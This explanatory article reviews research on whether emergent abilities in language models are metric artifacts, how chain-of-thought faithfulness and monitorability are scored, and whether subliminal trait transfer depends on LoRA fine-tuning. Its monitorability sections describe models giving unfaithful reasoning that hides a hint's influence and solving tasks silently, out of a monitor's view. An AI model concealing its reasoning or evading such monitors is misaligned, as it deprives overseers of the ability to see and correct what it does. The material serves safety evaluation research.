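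*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If we apply the formula and treat each answer as three independent digits, the per-digit accuracy p is the cube root of these figures, or 22, 43 and 93 percent. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by 21 points between the two smaller models and by 64 points between the two larger ones, while p rose by 64 points and then 44. Progress on single digits would therefore have been slowing down while accuracy on whole answers rose faster. This shows only that the explanation fits, since the calculation infers p from the accuracy instead of measuring it.

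The explanation also covers multiple-choice questions, although Wei and colleagues had thought it could not. The usual score gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. With two options, a model that raises the correct option's probability from 0.40 to 0.48 still scores 0, but at 0.52 it scores 1. If many questions are about equally hard for a model, this probability will pass 0.5 on them at about the same model size, and the average score will jump. The Brier score instead measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. With two options, one can calculate it as the square of one minus the correct option's probability, so probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.52 give scores of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.23, where lower is better.

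### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked GPT-3 and the related InstructGPT models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact match showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest models had accuracy above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

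This experiment is persuasive because only the scoring changed. If a jump in performance depends on how the same answers are scored, the jump alone can't be evidence that the larger model works in a new way.

For their second test they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should be visible under any reasonable metric. To search for jumps they used an existing formula, the emergence score:

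(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps between neighboring model sizes)

The result is negative if the model with the lowest score is larger than the model with the highest. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In a separate list that researchers annotated by hand, 4 of the 39 metrics showed emergence, and two of them, exact string match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

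The 92 percent is harder to interpret than it looks. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, then most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so the other metrics had a chance to show the same jumps. They also raise the problem of chance findings. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, some combination will probably produce a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is 88,000.)

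The count of 5 metrics also depends on a cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis treated a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100, and they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is 8.5, which is below even the looser cutoff of 20. Scores of 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 90 percent would give 850. The formula mostly measures how flat the curve is away from the jump, so it is a poor way to count jumps. The hand-annotated list is better evidence because it doesn't rely on the formula.

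Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score to rescore BIG-Bench tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then measured ability as the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this ability appeared suddenly at a certain network size. They got similar curves by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. This shows that a metric can produce a jump without a sudden change in the error. The experiments don't establish how many of the published jumps arose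 that way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What a smooth metric can hide

Berti and colleagues dispute several of these results. They argue that edit distance is a bad measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is only one token away from correct but off by 7,000. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the p^L explanation, which only requires per-digit accuracy to rise steadily.

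A more serious difficulty is that some digits are easier than others. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without being able to carry. If a family of models learned the easy digits at small sizes and learned to carry abruptly at a large one, average edit distance could still fall fairly steadily and hide the jump in carrying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar idea about language models as a whole, in which a model acquires many small skills abruptly but at different times, so the total loss still declines smoothly.

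Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic vertical axis of the graph that shows above-chance accuracy for every GPT-3 model. They read the graph as showing a significant jump, from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, between the last two model sizes. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to show that small models score above zero, and p^L itself predicts a steep rise at the end. But Berti and colleagues are right that Schaeffer and colleagues compared their formula with the data only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

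As further evidence, the survey lists tasks on which Wei and colleagues saw jumps even with metrics that give partial credit, including French-to-English translation. Translation is a weak example because it was scored with BLEU, which compares short sequences of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU scores themselves change abruptly. BLEU usually looks for matching sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero.

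Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raise the strongest objection to the smooth metrics in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. A model's loss on the correct answer can fall while the model remains unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, one model might assign each of four options a probability of 0.01, and a larger one might assign each 0.1 because it has learned what an answer to such a question generally looks like. The loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 2.3, but both models are guessing. This weakens the evidence from loss curves, including the check that Wei and colleagues ran on their six tasks.

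The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same weakness. On a four-option test in which each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 gets 0.75. The second model looks twice as good, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore argue that only a score below 0.75 on such a test shows any ability.

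Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LaMDA result. The four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted have two, two, four and five options. Some of the plotted scores are so low that Du and colleagues infer they were divided by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest model did better. On this reading, the smaller models improved smoothly because they went from guessing overconfidently to guessing cautiously, and the ability itself still appeared only at the largest size. The inference about the division may be wrong, but if it is right, the LaMDA test supports Wei and colleagues instead.

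Even where the p^L formula is correct, calling a jump an artifact can mislead in safety work. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step with probability 0.9 succeeds 12 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent at 0.95 and 82 percent at 0.99. The sharp rise comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but the attack is all or nothing too, so the danger rises just as sharply. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues is still useful in such a case, because it implies that evaluators could predict the rise by measuring the reliability of single steps.

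### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead of model size. Pretraining loss is a model's average loss on the general text it is trained on before any fine-tuning. They suspected that model size was the wrong quantity to use because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. For instance, Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

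Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each main model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, so the results for each dataset fell along a single curve.

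On eight of the datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues wrote this as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is now the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, f is a function that increases as the loss falls, and zero stands for random guessing. They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but only toward 0.75, the level of a model that gives every option equal probability.

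This is good evidence that not every threshold comes from a discontinuous metric, but it doesn't show a sudden leap, because performance climbed gradually after the threshold. Someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve would still be surprised, but would have time to notice the ability while it was weak. The continuous metrics also covered only the two exams. Math problems have open-ended answers that earn credit only if they are exactly right, so the threshold in the GSM8K curves could still come from p^L.

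It is also unclear which ability improves when a model's score on a multiple-choice exam rises above chance. The model must know something about the subject and also connect that knowledge to the letters A to D. Later work, discussed below, attributes the jumps on MMLU mainly to this answer format. If that is right, a model may know a lot of chemistry well before its MMLU score reflects it, and the result is conditional on the multiple-choice format.

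### Hundreds of runs at the same size

A further weakness of all this evidence is that a typical scaling curve uses only one run per model size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the same model is retrained with a different seed.

They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and received hints about digit positions, which makes generalizing to longer numbers possible. The experiment used 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs learning a method that worked on longer numbers and others largely failing.

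As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average over all seeds rose much more gradually, and so did the share of runs that reached at least 20 percent accuracy, apart from a sharp rise between two and three layers. A scaling curve with one run per size usually plots the most common result, so it tends to show the jump.

For example, suppose three model sizes have success probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent. A team that trains one model of each size has an 81 percent chance of seeing failure at the smallest size, success at the largest and a single jump between them. Half of those teams will see the jump before the middle size and half after it. Each of these teams would find an apparently clear critical size, although the probability of success rises by the same amount at each step.

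In a related task, counting from one number up to another, Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds per size. They found one seed whose results jumped as the model grew and another whose results improved almost in a straight line. The data and the other hyperparameters were the same. (A seed doesn't identify the "same" network at different sizes, since the starting weights of a small and a large model have no meaningful relation. Using one seed throughout is just a way to draw one run per size.)

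The clusters could be an artifact of exact match. With answers of 40 tokens, a run with p = 0.9 gets 1.5 percent of answers right, and a run with p = 0.99 gets 67 percent, so a small spread in p could look like a division between success and failure. To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems. The runs still formed two clusters on this measure, which changes smoothly if the loss on each token does.

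To get closer to real language models, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Pretraining such a model 80 times was infeasible, so they replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. With 10 percent, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and the other scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all the copies scored around chance or better. A larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

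The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster across the 80 copies. Two copies can therefore have similar loss on the training text even if only one of them can answer MMLU questions.

This is strong evidence that chance can decide whether a run acquires an ability, but it covers only a narrow case. The Qwen2.5 models had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions before the researchers removed part of their weights, so the experiment measured relearning. The two clusters also differed mainly in whether the models followed the answer format, not in how much they knew. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the jumps on MMLU to this format. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with hundreds of full pretraining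 runs of a large model.

Their experiments show another way an average can mislead. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among the runs that succeeded, accuracy kept improving with width, so the dip came from a lower success rate. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an effect of size, but they used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1 at every width, and the best learning rate can change with width. In Ootani's grokking experiments, changing weight decay alone greatly altered how often runs succeeded. The dip may be partly an artifact of keeping the settings fixed. The two clusters are harder to explain that way, because they appeared among runs that shared every setting.

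### Which explanation fits which jump?

The three accounts lead to different expectations about what a researcher would see in follow-up experiments:

| Explanation | With a continuous metric | With new seeds | Before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold in size (Wei and colleagues) or loss (Du and colleagues) | The threshold stays | It stays in about the same place | The ability is at chance level |
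| The metric (Schaeffer and colleagues) | The jump disappears | The smooth curve stays about the same | Partial credit rises steadily |
| Chance differences between runs (Zhao and colleagues) | Two clusters remain | The jump moves or disappears | A growing share of runs succeed |

The choice of metric best explains the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. The jump depended on how researchers marked the answers, and the smaller models already had some of the ability. Wei and colleagues' scores were accurate, but the claim that smaller models lacked the ability and that no one could have predicted it is an artifact of exact-match scoring and small test sets.

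The choice of metric doesn't fully explain emergence on multiple-choice exams. The threshold found by Du and colleagues remained under two continuous metrics, and so did the clusters found by Zhao and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum size below which no run succeeded. On the addition task, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A model may therefore need a minimum capacity to learn a task, with chance determining whether a particular run learns it. If so, the size at which a single run jumps is a poor estimate of that minimum, and a dangerous ability could appear in a smaller model than the published curve suggests.

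Other studies that Berti and colleagues review have conflicting results. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, and found sharp transitions in how much the models learned about the people, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. These transitions appeared in the loss. Sun and Wang analyzed two collections of public results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their study covers far more models than any other here, but that doesn't make it correspondingly strong evidence against thresholds, because the collections mix models that different teams trained on different data. If the threshold lies in the loss, such models would cross it at many different sizes, and the combined curve would look smooth.

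*Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that metrics account for some of the reported cases but not others. It cites sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It also notes that gradual changes in many parts of a network can together produce a sharp change in behavior. So even a jump that appears under every metric doesn't prove that something inside the model changed suddenly.

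A flat exact-match curve is very weak evidence that a dangerous ability won't emerge. Scores for partial progress, on a test large enough to detect rare successes, would have given early warning of the arithmetic jump. They might have given none for the exams, where the models were at chance by every measure until the loss fell far enough. With only one training run at each size, forecasters also can't tell how often another run would have turned out differently.

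### Perplexity as a limit on AI capabilities

This question became a policy matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits for their models and use perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Du and colleagues' findings support using loss rather than model size, but they had also warned that losses on different text are not directly comparable. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, made the same objection on December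 4, since each company measures its models on its own code. Kaplan also pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference arose after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would not have detected it. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs and which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

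## Does the measured honesty of a model's reasoning depend on the scoring rule?

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a jump in ability. Scoring rules cause a different problem when researchers test whether a model is honest about how it reached an answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasoning that produced the answer. If a model picks option B because the question mentions a professor who favors B, but justifies its choice with chemistry, its chain of thought is unfaithful.

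The honesty of a model's reasoning matters to overseers because they read it to find out what the model is about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends more investment in monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehavior, though it warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring chains of thought can work far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. But researchers can't directly compare the written reasoning with the model's true reasoning, so they have to use indirect tests, all of which need a scoring rule.

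### Counting changed answers

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, and they collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. They took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled.

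The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Two further experiments tested for other kinds of unfaithfulness. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come only from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning did little harm to accuracy, so the exact wording probably didn't encode hidden information that helped the model.

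To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a metric that took less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six tests it changed its answer more often than any smaller model too, so a graph of unchanged answers against size was V-shaped. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and that developers who need faithful explanations may do better with a smaller model.

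### Accuracy and favorite letters

An answer can stay the same for reasons unrelated to honesty, and one of them is that the model already knows it. Suppose a model is right on a fraction a of the questions without reasoning and on a fraction c with it. It must be right both times on at least a + c − 1 of them, and on those its answer hasn't changed. The share of changed answers is therefore at most

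2 − a − c

The model tested by Lanham and colleagues scored 96 percent on the science test ARC-Easy both with and without written reasoning. Since it got only 4 percent of the questions wrong in each case, its answer could change on at most 8 percent of them, however faithful its reasoning was. On AQuA it scored 28 and 43 percent, which is low enough that the scores set no such limit.

Lanham and colleagues expected part of this. They suggested that large models depend less on written reasoning because they can already predict the answer, and they said post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might add two numbers column by column internally and then write out the same steps. The metric would score that accurate description as unfaithful because the model didn't need it to get the answer.

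Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a second reason. They applied the metric to three families of public models, including Meta's Llama 2 and a small family called Pythia DPO. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, almost never changed its answer because it was choosing the same letter every time. Without reasoning, it scored 100 percent on a test where the right option was always A, and 26 percent after the researchers shuffled the options.

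To correct for such habits, they divided the metric by a measure of letter bias:

normalized unfaithfulness = U / N

U is the share of questions the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. N is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the options are shuffled, answering without reasoning both times.

Suppose two hypothetical models take a test with four options per question. Model S always answers A. Model L reliably answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, with or without reasoning, and picks at random on the rest. Its answers with and without reasoning match on all of the first group and a quarter of the second, so U is 85 percent. When the options are shuffled, the correct option keeps its old letter a quarter of the time, and L's random picks also match a quarter of the time, so N is 25 percent.

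| Model | U | N | Normalized unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (always answers A) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| L (knows 80% of the answers) | 85% | 25% | 3.4 |

S looks less faithful than L before normalization, but normalization reverses the order. A score of 1.0 means the answers agree no more often than the model's tendency to pick certain letters would predict.

The correction removes the letter bias, but the metric still doesn't measure faithfulness. A model that guesses at random without reasoning and is always right with it has a U and an N of 25 percent, so it also scores 1.0. Its answers depend entirely on its reasoning, yet it gets the same score as a model that ignores the question. Bentham and colleagues themselves advise against judging faithfulness by how often answers change.

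### What remains of the size trend

They also tried a more direct correction, in which the options appear in a different order with and without reasoning, so that a favorite letter no longer produces the same answer. The results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, include a real reversal like the one in the example:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning, options reordered | Same answer, options in the same order | Same answer, options reordered |
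|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO, 70 million | 26% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO, 2.8 billion | 28% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 54% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 65% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 77% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

With the options in the same order, the smallest Pythia model appears to be the least faithful of the five, and with the options reordered the largest Llama 2 model does. In the last column, the Pythia models are close to the 25 percent that chance would produce, and each Llama 2 score is within three points of the model's accuracy. (Reordering can change an answer by itself, so this version mixes two effects.)

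Across all models and tests, accuracy explained 2.5 percent of the variation in the original metric and 74 percent after normalization. Some of that correlation comes from the formula, because a model that can answer correctly still picks the same answer when its letter changes, which lowers N and raises the normalized score. With reordered options, accuracy explained 86 percent. That version doesn't divide by N, but its limit of 2 − a − c still ties it to accuracy. The exact percentages may also be slightly off, because the appendix appears to mix up some files. It lists a 2.85-billion-parameter model from Google's FLAN-T5 family as scoring 65 percent on ARC-Challenge but 28 percent on the easier ARC-Easy, where its results match those of the family's smallest model to the last digit.

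Letter bias explains much of the left side of the V, where small models seem unfaithful. The Pythia models also produced a V, with its low point at 1 billion parameters, and normalization made it much shallower. The evidence for the right side is stronger. Larger Llama 2 models still changed their answers less often after normalization, and Lanham and colleagues had seen the same trend on addition problems, which have no answer letters to favor. It is unknown whether letter bias affected their small models, because Anthropic never released them.

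There is good evidence that larger models depend less on written reasoning to answer questions of a given difficulty. The claim that their reasoning is less faithful is an artifact of a scoring rule that rates a model as less faithful when it can answer without the reasoning. There is therefore little reason to choose a weaker model to get more honest explanations.

### Three scores for the same answers

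In many later studies, researchers instead add a hint that points to a wrong option and keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option. This excludes cases in which the model ignores the hint because it knows the answer, which removes the most obvious accuracy problem. The chain of thought is scored as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, but researchers then have to decide what counts as acknowledgment.

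Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same 10,276 cases in three ways. In each case, one of 12 open-weight models had switched to the hinted answer. The first method searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then sent any unmatched case to a panel of three language models. The third used a single judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 percent, respectively.

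The figures for the text patterns are inconsistent, since the rates that Young lists for each type of hint average out to about 82 percent rather than 74.4. Those for the pipeline and for Sonnet do add up, and the gap between them depends heavily on the hint:

| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
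| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information obtained unethically | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For the opinion hints, the pipeline accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. In a typical disputed text, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, then gives an analysis and reports that it also arrived at B. The pipeline accepts this text because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet rejects it because it doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer. Young regards both readings as defensible. Which one suits an overseer depends on the purpose. A mention is enough to alert them to the hint, but if they take the text at face value, they would wrongly believe that the model reached B independently.

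The choice of scorer also changed the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent under the pipeline and 74.8 percent under Sonnet. Young cites an earlier study that reported 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 with a different prompt and model version. Young recommends scoring the same data with at least two methods and reporting the range. The Sonnet judgments cost $48.99 in total, so expense is not a good reason to use only one method.

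Young had no human labels to show which scorer was closer to a careful reader's view. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a GPT-5-based judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of 120 cases, so a judge can evidently be reliable when it has a precise question. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.73. Between Young's pipeline and Sonnet, kappa was 0.28 overall and 0.06 for opinion hints.

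Human labels don't solve the problem either, because accuracy affects them too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examines chains of thought that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful, and reports that 69 percent of the unfaithful ones led to wrong answers. Each detection method is scored by how often it ranks an unfaithful example above a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Checking only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric, while a language-model judge scored 0.782. On wrong answers alone, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge's score fell to 0.679.

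In these labels, inaccurate answers are associated with unfaithful reasoning, whereas the metric of Lanham and colleagues makes accurate models look unfaithful. The two approaches evidently measure different things. People may also find reasoning less believable when they know it leads to a wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses a third definition, looking for unstated biases and clearly illogical shortcuts in answers to ordinary questions. A model that acknowledges every planted hint could still fail this test.

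### From faithfulness to monitorability

Much current work studies what an overseer can detect instead of what a model's true reasoning is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this approach. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's monitorability by how well overseers can catch its bad behavior. A chain of thought could leave out much of the model's computation and still be useful under this definition.

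OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a score called g-mean², which is the monitor's true positive rate times its true negative rate. If a monitor flags 90 percent of the cases in which a hint influenced the answer and clears 80 percent of the others, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

The accuracy objection is much weaker here, since a model that ignores the hint and answers correctly doesn't count as a failure. But a stronger model will tend to be swayed only on harder questions, so two models may still be scored on different questions. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If an answer changes by chance when a hint is present, a monitor that correctly reports no influence is marked as having missed one.

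Researchers deal with this in several ways. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) includes only cases where the hint or other intervention changes at least 5 percent of outputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the detection rate by the share of results that the intervention caused, much as Bentham and colleagues divided by letter bias, and caps the result at 1. If the intervention caused 60 percent of the results and the monitor flags 45 percent, the score is 0.75. This formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) points out that using the same samples to select cases and to score them introduces a bias, and removes it by splitting the samples. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*,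 released a similar filter with OpenAI's test code.

Young's objection applies fully, because g-mean² measures a model and a particular monitor together. OpenAI's main results use GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor, and the same chains of thought could score lower with a weaker one.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses two measures that it calls imperfect proxies. One is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning. AISI also measures this, using mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student at most 6 minutes.

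This proxy measures accuracy without written reasoning, which distorted the metric of Lanham and colleagues. Here researchers want to measure it, because a model can keep its reasoning out of view only on tasks it can do without writing. The proxy is a sound measure of that ability, but it would be misleading as a measure of honesty, because a model that can work silently may still write down what it is doing. Almost any more capable model will also look worse on it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the ability to do tasks without written reasoning rises as models get better at predicting text.

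OpenAI's other proxy is controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. The assumption is that a model with little control over its reasoning would also struggle to disguise it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested the link between controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that it depended on the choice of instruction and monitorability test. Twelve models are also too few for a precise estimate. When Young compared two rankings of 12 models, the correlation was 0.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

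## Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student model took on a trait of its teacher model from data that seemed unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. Developers who train one model on data written by another therefore can't rely on reading the data and removing anything that might teach the new model a bad trait.

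In June 2026, another team claimed that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it learns only a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. If they were right, a developer could avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning. In July, a third team showed that much of the evidence for this claim came from the choice of learning rate and from small datasets, and it published a fuller paper in November.

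### How a love of cats passes through numbers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, which is an instruction that stands at the start of every conversation. It tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
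3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining requests and replies. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal in many different wordings and count how often it names a cat.

After this training, students often name cats far more than before. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. With Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, they saw it only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Later teams have mostly studied open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues had trained theirs with LoRA at rank 8.

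### An inverted U

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B students at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and also with full fine-tuning. They generated six datasets per animal, each with 10,000 number lists. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name. When an animal transferred at all, transfer was usually weak at the lowest ranks, rose to a peak and then fell. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and at higher ranks for owls, wolves and eagles. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

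The team also varied the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. One alternative named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and another was empty. The percentages of answers containing "wolf" were as follows, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model:

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
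|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Empty | Empty | 13.1 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 11.4 |

The inverted U was clear when training and testing both used the Qwen prompt. Switching to the ChatGPT prompt for testing nearly removed the effect. Students still mentioned wolves 16 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model, but students trained with an empty prompt had almost the same rates under the ChatGPT prompt. The model probably mentions wolves more often under that prompt regardless of its training.

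To find where the effect arises, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual words of the input. They recovered most of the effect when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and saw very little when it was active everywhere except at that word. They concluded that subliminal learning seems to be "a fragile artifact of LoRA hyperparameters and finetuning context".

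Their table gives a reason to doubt the claim about rank. With the ChatGPT prompt, students at rank 2 said "wolf" 61 percent of the time, so two directions were evidently enough to hold the preference. Something else must explain why students at rank 2 almost never said it with the Qwen prompt.

### One learning rate for every rank

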